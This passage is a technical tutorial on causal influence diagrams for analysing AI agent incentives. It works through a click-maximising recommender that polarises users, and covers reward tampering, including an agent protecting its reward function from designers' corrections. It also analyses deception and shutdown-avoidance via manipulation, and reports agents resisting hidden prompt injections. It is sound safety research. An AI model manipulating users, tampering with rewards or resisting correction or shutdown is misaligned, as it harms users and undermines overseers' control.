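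If nobody recorded the weather, B's reports could replace it in the formula. If nobody recorded B either, no formula would work, because two models could match on everything observed and still differ on the effect of forcing A. The effect would then not be identifiable. Two teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that whenever they can't remove the do-operator from an expression for a causal effect, the effect is not identifiable from observations. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) republishes one of the proofs online.

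### Adding decisions and goals

A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal diagram, whose ordinary variables are called chance nodes. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes represent what the agent maximises, and they have no children. As in the umbrella example, the arrows into a decision node are information links, so the node's parents are exactly what the agent observes when it chooses.

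The diagram alone contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model adds background variables, their distribution, and a function for every node except the decisions. The agent supplies the missing function, called its policy, which maps what it observes, and possibly some private randomness, to a choice. Once we fix a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model and can ask about interventions and counterfactuals as before. An optimal policy gives the highest expected total utility.

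We can draw such a diagram for Everitt and colleagues' example of a system that recommends posts to a user and gets its reward from clicks.

1. The decision D is which posts to show. The utility U is clicks.
2. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's opinions on seeing them, O₂. This gives D → U and O₂ → U.
3. Those opinions depend on the user's original opinions, O₁, and on the posts, which gives O₁ → O₂ and D → O₂.
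4. The system can't see O₁. It has an estimate M, which it bases on the user's past behaviour. This gives O₁ → M and the information link M → D.

Each missing arrow represents a claim that should be checked. For example, the diagram has no arrow O₁ → U, which means that the original opinions affect clicks only through the resulting opinions and the posts.

To turn this into a structural causal influence model, suppose every user leans mildly left or mildly right, with equal probability, and the estimate is correct 80% of the time. The system can show a neutral post, a left-wing one or a right-wing one. A partisan post that matches the user's lean may turn a mild view into a strong one.

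| Post | Chance that the view becomes strong | Click rate if mild | Click rate if strong | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partisan, matches the user's lean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Partisan, opposes the user's lean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

There are nine deterministic policies, since the system can pick any of three posts for each of two estimates. The best policy is to show the partisan post that matches the estimate, which averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 clicks per post.

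A nested counterfactual shows that the whole advantage of partisan posts comes from changing the user's opinions. If users saw a matching partisan post but held the opinions they would have had after a neutral one, they would click with probability 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a neutral post. The direct effect of switching a user from a neutral post to a matching partisan one is therefore −0.1, while the total effect is +0.2. Graphical tests can detect from the arrows alone that an incentive to change opinions is possible.

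### Modelling choices and how mistakes show

A single node for the user's opinions would create a loop, with an arrow from the opinions to the estimate, an information link from the estimate to the posts, and an arrow from the posts back to the opinions. A loop like this usually means that one node should be split in two, here the opinions before and after the user sees the posts. Merging a measurement with what it measures is a harder mistake to notice, because it creates no loop. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a system recommends how many calories to eat and uses a step count as a proxy for physical activity. A single "activity" node for both would imply that the system observes activity perfectly.

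Mistakes about what the agent observes lead to wrong predictions of its performance. If the modeller gives the recommender a link from O₁ itself, the model predicts 0.7 clicks per post, but the real system can get only 0.58. If the modeller leaves out the link from the estimate, the best policy appears to be showing everyone neutral posts.

A diagram may also leave out an unobserved variable altogether. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) begins with a diagram copied from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state here is a record of the user's recent clicks. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs.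 Their states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the diagram implies a false independence. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and can be changed by recommendations. Without this node, the diagram can't show how recommendations influence the user. In their small simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with early recommendations, because this made later ones more successful.

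If the aim is to predict what the trained system will do, the utility node should be the reward used in training. Suppose the recommender's designers value each click at 1 but count each view that becomes strong as a loss of 0.5. A matching partisan post is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, less than a neutral one. A diagram with this utility predicts neutral posts for everyone, but a system optimised for clicks shows partisan ones. Even with the right reward, the diagram predicts the behaviour of an optimal policy, which training may not reach.

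The modeller must also decide whether the diagram describes training or deployment. To remove the incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. A diagram of the deployed system then has no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that whether this removes the incentive depends on how the developers obtained the predictive model. If they fitted it to past clicks, its predictions include the effect of past changes in opinion. With the numbers above, it would predict 0.7 clicks for a matching partisan post, and the system would still show such posts. To remove the incentive, the model would have to predict 0.4, the click rate with opinions unchanged.

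Another approach is to optimise the policy with a deliberately false causal model in which posts don't affect opinions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this as hiding the incentive rather than removing it by restricting what the system can influence. In the false model, following the estimate earns only 0.34 clicks, so the system shows neutral posts. The modeller needs the false diagram to predict what the system chooses and the true one to predict how its posts affect users.

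When training and deployment differ in only a few places, Pearl's selection diagrams add a node that points to each mechanism that changes. Suppose a company runs a randomised trial of a new post format in which a quarter of users are young. Young users click on it 60% of the time and older users 40%, so the average is 45%. If three-quarters of users are young at deployment and nothing else differs, the do-calculus justifies reweighting by age, which gives 55%. If the added node also pointed to clicks, the trial's click rates for each age group might not apply at deployment.

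### Repeated decisions

Everitt and colleagues' definitions cover a single decision. To apply them to a longer process, one can treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision, or fix the policies for later decisions in advance. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead draw every time step.

Drawing only the first step can reverse the prediction. Suppose the recommender observes the user's lean, and a post changes the user's opinions only after the user has decided whether to click. A partisan post that matches the user's lean then gets 0.4 clicks in the first step, against 0.5 for a neutral one, so a one-step diagram predicts neutral posts. Over two steps, partisan posts get 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 clicks and neutral ones get 1.0.

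Full diagrams soon become too large to solve by trying every policy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) builds them from smaller models. These structural causal decision models add limits on what the agent may choose and allow "open" variables, which have neither parents nor a probability distribution. Two models connect through the variables they share, and an open variable in one can take its value from the other.

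We can solve the later model first only if the best later decisions do not depend on the earlier policy. According to Benthall and Lujan, this holds if the later decisions and their parents d-separate the bridge from the later utilities. We can then find the best result for each value of the bridge and use these results to solve the earlier model. If each model has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 values, the search falls from 1,000,000 combinations to about 11,000 cases.

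In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and the bridge is the money saved. If high spending now makes the same spending feel less satisfying later, the bridge must include earlier spending as well as savings. The two-step recommender fails the condition because the system can't observe the strength of the user's views, which affects later clicks. The best second post is the same type as the first, partisan or neutral. The sequential method would still work if the system kept a record of the first post, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

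A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time, with a variable for how much the agent discounts the future. It can treat memory as something the agent pays for, as a firm pays for cloud storage. Benthall and Lujan argue that this goes beyond the usual model of decisions under partial observation, in which the agent updates its beliefs correctly without using any resources. They leave efficient algorithms and settings with several agents to later work.

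### An independence condition for value

Modellers usually decide by judgement which variables should have arrows into a utility node. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule based on the causal diagram. He defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

His condition is that once we know a variable's children, its value does not depend on any other variables except its ancestors. This mirrors the rule for probability, where a variable is independent of its other non-descendants once we know its parents. The corresponding path test is d-separation with every arrow reversed.

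For example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, or both, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. Once we know whether the patient got relief and whether the reaction occurred, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the drug. It still matters beforehand, because it changes the probability of a reaction and so the drug's expected utility.

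The modeller creates a utility node for each variable that matters in itself, with arrows from that variable and its children. If the recommender's designers care about resulting opinions as well as clicks, they need one utility node for clicks and another with arrows from both resulting opinions and clicks. If they object to any change in opinions, they add a utility node with arrows from the original opinions and their child, the resulting opinions.

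The condition requires the diagram to include every shared effect of its variables. Someone may value orange juice and a medicine independently until they learn that the two interact to cause a side effect. This requirement makes the condition hard to refute, since a missing shared effect could explain any unexpected dependence between values. But it also gives the modeller something specific to look for. Vassend also assumes a single known diagram without cycles. His condition concerns what people should value given their causal beliefs, so it can't replace checking which reward a system was trained on.

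### Agents that draw their own diagrams

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues had language-model agents draw influence diagrams of their own tasks. The agent first builds a diagram from the user's instruction and the available actions, and a program checks it for errors such as cycles. The program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the prompt, along with an instruction to consider the consequences of each action. After each step, the agent may update the diagram with what it has learned.

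The researchers tested four models from 2024 on up to three benchmarks, which covered mobile phone control, risky code execution, and explicitly harmful requests. These are the shares of risky or harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents refused.

| Benchmark | Existing safety prompt | Influence diagram, never updated | Influence diagram, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (35 high-risk tasks) | 26% | 37% | 80% |
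| RedCode-Exec (4,050 cases) | 31% | 46% | 47% |
| AgentHarm (176 harmful tasks) | 74% | 85% | 87% |

Updating helped most on the phone tasks, where risks often appear only after the agent has started. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. In the other two benchmarks, the danger is usually visible in the original request.

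On low-risk phone tasks, the completion rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were up to 14 percentage points lower with this method than with the other prompts, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. Each action also cost about three times as much, although using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on the code benchmark with little change in safety. Some of the safety gain may come from the extra reasoning the method requires rather than from the causal structure. A fair test would give another agent the same budget to write an ordinary list of risks.

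The diagrams are also only as reliable as the model that draws them. Ten of the phone tasks hid malicious instructions in messages or posts. Using the diagrams increased the number of attacks resisted from one to seven for GPT-4o, from seven to ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from zero to one for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-72B resisted three with or without them. In some of their failures, the hidden instructions led Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

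## Testing what an agent has an incentive to know or control

The recommender from the last section chooses posts, D, to maximise clicks, U. It sees only an estimate, M, of the user's original opinions, O₁. Its posts can affect the user's resulting opinions, O₂, which affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues ask four questions about such diagrams: which variables the agent would benefit from knowing, which ones its best decisions respond to, which ones it would benefit from controlling, and which ones it can use its decision to control. For diagrams with a single decision, they answer each question with a definition and a test that uses only the arrows.

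The last section's numbers help answer the first three questions. The estimate of whether a user leans left or right is correct 80% of the time. Partisan posts that match the estimate get 0.58 clicks per post, compared with 0.50 for neutral posts.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if observing it raises the agent's best expected utility. Seeing the estimate raises the system's expected clicks from 0.50 to 0.58, so the estimate is worth 0.08 clicks. Seeing the original opinions as well would raise them to 0.70, so the opinions are worth another 0.12.

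To test a variable X on the diagram:

1. If there is no arrow from X to the decision, add one.
2. Find the utility nodes that the decision can affect.
3. Check whether X is d-separated from them given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

If X is d-separated, it has no value of information in any model that fits the diagram. Otherwise, it has value of information in at least one such model. The original opinions can have value of information because the path O₁ → O₂ → U stays open when M and D are known. The estimate can too, because the path M ← O₁ → O₂ → U is open. The test doesn't apply to the resulting opinions, because an arrow from them to the decision would create a loop.

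The test is sound because if X is d-separated from the utility, X makes no difference to expected utility once we fix the decision and the other observations. A decision that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X.

Completeness is harder to prove, because information about the utility is not always useful. In the umbrella example, the second sensor provided 0.21 bits about the weather but didn't improve the decision. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this in an attempted proof in 1999. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing a model in which the agent has to match a hidden random value at the far end of the open path. If the path has no colliders, the variables along it copy that value to X. If it has colliders, each one shows only whether the random values on either side of it match.

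For example, suppose an agent sees a coin X and a light W, which is on when X matches a hidden coin Q. The agent earns 1 for guessing Q correctly. It is always right if it sees both X and W, but only half the time if it sees W alone. Seeing X is therefore worth 0.5, even though X by itself carries no information about Q.

### Removing the links an agent does not need

An information link is nonrequisite if the observation at its tail fails the test above. Deleting all such links gives the reduced diagram. The original recommender's diagram stays the same because its only information link is requisite. But if the system saw the original opinions directly, the estimate would be d-separated from clicks, and we would delete M → D.

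There is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links. Proving this requires showing that the agent can ignore several observations at once, not just each one separately. This follows from the intersection rule, which d-separation always satisfies but probabilistic independence may not.

The reduction also saves computation. Without the estimate, for example, the recommender would have three deterministic policies to compare instead of nine.

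The tests for response incentives and value of control use the reduced diagram. The test for instrumental control incentives uses the full one.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if, with the policy held fixed, forcing X to a different value would change the decision in some circumstances. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A diagram allows a response incentive on X exactly when its reduced version has a directed path from X to the decision.

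The recommender has the path O₁ → M → D, so there can be a response incentive on both the original opinions and the estimate. With the numbers above, both incentives exist, because changing a user's lean usually changes the estimate, and the best policy follows the estimate.

The proof of soundness is that if the reduced diagram has no such path, forcing X to a new value can't affect a policy that uses only the needed links, and at least one such policy is optimal. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues reuse the hidden value from the last proof, but let X control whether the signal about that value gets through. Forcing X to zero erases the signal, so no policy can do better than chance. An optimal policy normally matches the hidden value every time, so its decision must have changed in at least some cases.

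The main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, but the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The most accurate predictor will therefore respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs.

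Race has a response incentive here but no value of information, because it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the high school. If the university hides the high school from the predictor, the response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information, so the predictor would use a proxy for race if it found one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision for some people. If there is no response incentive, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair, but the diagram can't rule out that a predictor trained on limited data will pick up a chance correlation with gender.

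### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing how that variable is determined, as well as making its usual decision. A diagram allows this exactly when its reduced version has a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

Every variable in the recommender except the decision has such a path. If the system could make the estimate perfectly accurate, it would gain 0.12 clicks. If it could choose the resulting opinions, it would give every user a strong view that matches the post and get 0.90 clicks, a gain of 0.32.

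Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give an example that shows why the test needs the reduced diagram. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has arrived. In the full diagram, a path runs from the newspaper through his decision to the grass. But the newspaper is irrelevant to how much water the grass needs, so the link from it to his decision is nonrequisite. Deleting that link removes the path, which shows that he has nothing to gain from controlling newspaper deliveries.

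The soundness proof again relies on an optimal policy that ignores unneeded links. Under that policy, changing X has no effect on utility unless the reduced diagram contains a path from X to utility. The completeness proof constructs an example for each of two kinds of path. If the path avoids the decision, every variable along it copies X, which is normally 0, so setting X to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, X determines whether a useful signal reaches the agent.

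### Instrumental control incentives

The system would gain from controlling the user's original opinions, but it can't, because they come before its decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if controlling that variable is useful and the agent's decision can affect it.

In a simpler recommender, every user starts out moderate, and the system shows either ordinary or polarising posts. A polarising post makes a user extreme with probability 0.6. Extreme users click with probability 0.8 and moderate users with probability 0.5, whichever type of post they see. Polarising posts therefore have a click probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, compared with 0.50 for ordinary posts.

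Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if changing the first copy changes its expected utility. Here, the best policy shows polarising posts and gets 0.68 clicks. Switching only the copy that affects opinions to "ordinary" lowers clicks to 0.50. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the resulting opinions, and influencing them accounts for the whole gain of 0.18.

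In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if some decision d satisfies

E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

under every optimal policy, for some values of the observations. X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d.

The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The recommender has one such path, D → O₂ → U. Clicks are also at the end of a path from the decision, so the system can have an incentive to control them too. Deleting unneeded information links wouldn't change the result, because a path that starts at the decision can't return to it without creating a loop.

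If there is no path from the decision through X to the utility, then either the decision can't affect X, so X_d is just X, or X can't affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In both cases, the two sides of the equation are equal. Conversely, if there is a path, suppose the decision is 0 or 1 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but setting X to the value it would have had if the decision were 0 reduces the utility to 0.

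### Possible incentives and actual ones

These tests are complete in the sense that no other test based only on the diagram could rule out more incentives. A positive result means that some model with the diagram's arrows has the incentive, but the real system may not.

| Incentive | Diagram | Partisan posts tailored to the user | Polarising posts that affect everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know the original opinions | possible | worth 0.12 clicks | none |
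| To know the estimate | possible | worth 0.08 | none |
| To respond to either | possible | yes | no |
| To control the estimate, if it could | possible | worth 0.12 | none |
| To control the resulting opinions, if it could | possible | worth 0.32 | worth 0.12 |
| To use posts to control the resulting opinions | possible | yes | yes |
| To use posts to control the original opinions | impossible | no | no |

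In the simpler recommender, everyone should get a polarising post, so information about the user has no value. The diagram also doesn't show whether an incentive is worth 0.01 clicks or 0.3, and working that out requires a model with numbers.

A negative result is more informative, but it is only as reliable as the diagram. Suppose polarising posts made every user extreme and ordinary posts made nobody extreme. The posts would then determine opinions exactly, so a modeller could leave out the arrow O₂ → U and attribute every click directly to the posts. This diagram would fit the data under any policy but wrongly show no incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that the arrows must be causally correct. To detect the mistake, the modeller would have to change opinions independently of the posts and see whether clicks changed.

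The definitions also concern optimal policies. A weak system may never discover that polarising users increases its reward, and a system trained on one reward may behave as if it had another objective. Incentives are a better guide to a system's behaviour when the system is better at maximising the objective in the diagram.

In the preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026), Su calls the analysis of Everitt and colleagues descriptive and argues that whether adding an incentive changes behaviour must be measured separately. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated the agents' resources, such as more computation, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. More computation could explain that improvement without any response to incentives.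 The experiment doesn't test the four graphical criteria, which concern what a system optimises, not the rewards described in its prompt. But it supports the narrower point that telling a model about a reward may have no effect on what it does.

A more direct test would be to train systems with and without a particular path in their objective and compare what they do.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

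Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks a model predicts. This replaces the utility node with one that has arrows only from the posts and the estimate. The path D → O₂ → U disappears, so the system no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the resulting opinions. It can still have an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it tries to show posts that suit the user.

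In the simpler recommender, the predictor estimates 0.50 clicks for both types of post. The company loses the extra 0.18 clicks that came from making users extreme. Because the two types now tie, the system has no incentive to favour or avoid polarising posts, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could still polarise 60% of users. With tailored posts, partisan posts do worse than neutral ones when their effect on opinions is not counted, so there is no tie.

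A less obvious drawback of the redesign is that the system gains nothing by learning that the estimate is wrong or that a user's interests have changed for ordinary reasons. Given the estimate, the original opinions are d-separated from predicted clicks, so they no longer have value of information. Someone else has to keep the estimate accurate without reintroducing the effects of past posts into the predictions.

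### Path-specific objectives

The same idea applies beyond recommenders. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A path-specific objective counts an action's effect on reward along every path except those through the delicate variables. To calculate it, we set these variables to the values they would have had under some default action. In the simpler recommender, with ordinary posts as the default, a polarising post scores 0.50 instead of 0.68.

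Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables. They also show that several earlier proposals are versions of the same method, including the recommender that uses predictions from a fixed model of the user. Calculating the objective is harder, because when an action has effects over several time steps, experiments can't generally determine the required counterfactual values without further assumptions. An accurate simulation can determine them.

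In one of two simulations used to test the method, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. A long path earned a reward of 1. A short path earned 10, but a person was standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and took the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which scored each plan as if the person were still on the path, took the long one. If a random error put the person in the river anyway, this agent took the short path. It avoids using the person's position as a means to its reward but still takes advantage of changes it didn't seek.

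The other simulation modelled a recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and returned more often if they clicked. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

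Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed as a side effect. They consider stability hard to prove, and users' preferences were not stable in their simulation.

### Reward tampering

An agent that maximises reward may be able to increase it by interfering with the process that produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information that function receives about the world.

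In the paper's running example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area and earns 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Suppose one diamond and three rocks are within reach. The agent can earn at most 1 if it leaves the reward program alone, but 4 if it can change the program so that rocks also count as +1. The diagram has a path from the agent's action through the later reward function to the reward, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

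One remedy is to score future states with the current reward function, even if the program later changes. Delivering all four objects is then worth −2, and changing the program doesn't help because there is no longer a path through the later function's scores.

Another path may remain if the later function will determine the agent's future actions, because the agent may then have an incentive to protect the current function from changes, even its designers' corrections. The paper also counts preventing such changes as tampering, so designers have to check this path too.

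Separately, an agent might tamper with the information that reaches the reward function, for example by placing a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. Together, the paper's design principles remove the incentives for both kinds of tampering. Because the argument depends on paths being absent from the diagram, it doesn't weaken as agents become more capable. But it assumes that the diagram is correct and that the agent pursues the objective in it. The paper leaves aside the possibility that a trained system acquires a different goal.

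### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, deleting one nonrequisite link can make another link nonrequisite. Suppose an assistant reads a weather forecast and advises a manager, who can see the weather directly. The payoff depends on the weather and on the manager's choice. The manager doesn't need the advice, so we delete the link from the advice to the manager's choice. The advice then can't affect the payoff, so the assistant doesn't need the forecast.

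van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, repeat this step until no unnecessary links are left. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. They prove that a chance variable can have value of information for a decision exactly when the link between them survives. The theorem covers soluble diagrams, in which one can find the best rule for each later decision without knowing the rules for earlier ones.

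The completeness proof can't simply reuse the single-decision model, because a later decision might make the earlier one unnecessary. For example, if the agent can see a coin at both decisions, it can match the coin at the later one, whatever it chose earlier. The proof therefore makes the later decision depend on the earlier one in a way that reveals what the agent knew when it made the earlier one.

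Suppose two boxes each contain a random bit, and a fair coin selects one of the boxes. An agent first chooses a box to open. It then names a box and the bit inside, and this second decision can depend on which box is open and what is in it, but not on the coin. The agent earns 1 if the bit is correct and another 1 if it named the selected box. If it can see the coin before the first decision, it can always earn 2 by opening the selected box, then naming that box and its bit. If it can't, the best it can do is open either box and name that box and its bit. This earns 1.5 on average, because the open box is the selected one half the time. Seeing the coin is therefore worth 0.5.

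Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to an AI that receives a suggestion from a person before each action. The test keeps the links from the suggestions, so the suggestions can contain useful information about the reward. This supports an earlier claim that such a system can use people's orders to learn what they want, but it doesn't show that the system will always obey those orders. The test is available in PyCID, an open-source program for analysing influence diagrams.

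The theorem does not cover memories of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose an agent observes its first decision when making its second, and both decisions affect the payoff directly. The link from the first decision to the second survives, but it has no value because the agent can fix the first decision in advance and plan the second around it.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study agents that forget important information. In their simplest example, an agent sees a coin and writes 0 or 1 on a card. Later, it sees only the card and has to say how the coin landed. Seeing the card raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, so the card is worth 0.5. The diagram isn't soluble, because the agent should copy the card if its first rule was to copy the coin, and reverse the card if its first rule was to reverse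 the coin.

A test by Lee and Bareinboim can show that some past decisions are safe to forget. It requires several conditions, and Carey and colleagues prove that one of them is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. They leave open whether the others are necessary, so nobody knows whether the test is complete.

These results cover only value of information. For the other three incentives, treating the whole policy as a single decision still works, but it no longer shows which decision has the incentive.

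### Intention and deception

An instrumental control incentive is close to an intention, but the two can differ. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The test is whether the agent would act differently if its decision couldn't affect the variable. With the tailored posts, the recommender passes because it would switch from partisan to neutral posts if posts couldn't change opinions.

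Now suppose users with mild views click on matching partisan posts 70% of the time instead of 40%. The best policy still follows the estimate and gets 0.68 clicks. If posts couldn't change opinions, the same policy would get 0.58, which is still better than 0.50 for neutral posts. There is an instrumental control incentive because influence on opinions adds clicks, but the system would show the same posts without it. The two definitions therefore disagree about this system, although both lead to the same test on the diagram.

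When there are several decisions, the path from an action to its intended outcome may pass through later decisions. Carey and colleagues point out that each of those decisions must then benefit from the observation that comes before it on the path. For example, a recommender might polarise users now so that their clicks reveal which posts to show them later. If the record of clicks has no value for the later decision, the system can't be polarising users for this reason, though it might still do so for another.

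The same reasoning applies to deception if we add a node for what a person believes. A system can use a false belief as a means only if there is a path from its decision through that belief to its utility. Without such a path, the system may still mislead people as a side effect. With one, the system could benefit from changing the belief, but the diagram doesn't show whether it would do so by informing the person or deceiving them. To determine that, we also need to know which beliefs would be true and which would increase the system's utility.

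### Shutdown

A safe system should respond to a shutdown request but have no incentive to control whether the request comes, and the tests can check for both properties. Utility indifference, an older method, removes the instrumental control incentive on the request by compensating the agent for the reward it would lose if a person asked it to stop. But Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that such an agent need not keep the shutdown mechanism working, make sure the person is properly informed, or avoid creating other agents that won't shut down.

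They propose three conditions on the agent's actual behaviour instead:

- Obedience: if someone forces the request to be "shut down", the agent always shuts down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of utility, set at zero.

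Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does the person no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other situations, the expected result is at least as good as stopping. The overall average is therefore at least as good as the average from always stopping, and caution ensures that this is at least zero.

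For example, suppose that talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and that stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and stops when asked, the average value per user is 0.5. If it persuades everyone to continue, the average falls to 0.

Vigilance also rules out deceiving the person or withholding information from them to avoid a shutdown they need. Caution rules out an agent that stays on by making itself so indispensable that stopping it would do serious damage. The conditions still allow some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power could satisfy all three if the cure benefited the user more than the manipulation harmed them.

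## Modelling games and predictors, and finding which variables are decisions

The incentive tests apply to one agent in an environment that doesn't respond to its policy. For example, a user clicks on a post because of its content, whatever rule selected it. But an employer who wants to know what a degree is worth has to consider who chooses to get one, and that depends on whom employers hire. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to players who choose their policies with each other in mind.

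In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision and utility node belongs to a player, and each player maximises the expected total of their own utility nodes. A set of policies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

### Which decision to solve first

A shop sees its stock level X, which is normal or excessive with equal probability, and sets a price D₁ of 10 or 5. A customer sees the price and makes a decision D₂, whether to buy. The customer also knows the item's value to them, Y, which is 12 with probability 0.6 and 7 otherwise. The shop's utility U₁ is the price if it makes a sale. If it has excess stock and makes no sale, it pays 4 for storage. The customer's utility U₂ is Y minus the price if they buy, and 0 otherwise.

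Koller and Milch call a decision D′ strategically relevant to D if the player who chooses the rule for D needs to consider the rule for D′. To test this on the diagram:

1. Add a new parent Π′ to D′, which stands for the rule used there.
2. Find the utility nodes that belong to the player who controls D and that D can affect.
3. Check whether Π′ is d-separated from them given D and everything the player observes at D.

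D′ is strategically relevant to D exactly when Π′ is not d-separated from those utility nodes.

The customer's rule is relevant to the shop, because the path Π₂ → D₂ → U₁ is open when the shop knows only its stock and its price. The shop's rule is not relevant to the customer, because the customer already knows the price, which blocks Π₁ → D₁ → U₂. Knowing the price also opens the path Π₁ → D₁ ← X, but this path does not lead to U₂, because the stock level affects only the shop's utility.

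We can therefore solve the customer's decision first. The customer should always buy at a price of 5, but at 10 only if the item is worth 12. When stock is normal, a price of 10 then earns the shop 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is more than 5, so the shop should charge 10. With excess stock, a price of 10 earns only 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, so the shop should charge 5. Solving the decisions in this order takes six comparisons, one for each situation a player might face, whereas there are 64 pairs of deterministic policies.

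The order also rules out empty threats. Suppose the customer announces that they will never pay 10. If the shop believes this, it always charges 5, and the customer gains 5 on average instead of 3.1. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, because the customer never has to carry out the threat. But a customer who values the item at 12 and is charged 10 would gain 2 by buying it.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to define subgames, the parts of a game that can be solved separately. The customer's decision is a subgame in the diagram but not in a conventional game tree. This is because the customer can't tell which branch of the tree the stock level has put them on, and a subgame of a tree can't include only some of the branches that a player can't tell apart. Analysing the diagram's subgames can therefore rule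 out threats that the same analysis of the tree would allow.

Suppose excess stock is also older and worth less to the customer. This adds an arrow X → U₂, and the path Π₁ → D₁ ← X → U₂ is open. The customer needs to know the shop's rule to judge whether a low price signals old stock. Each decision is now relevant to the other, so we have to solve them together.

### Policies that depend on each other

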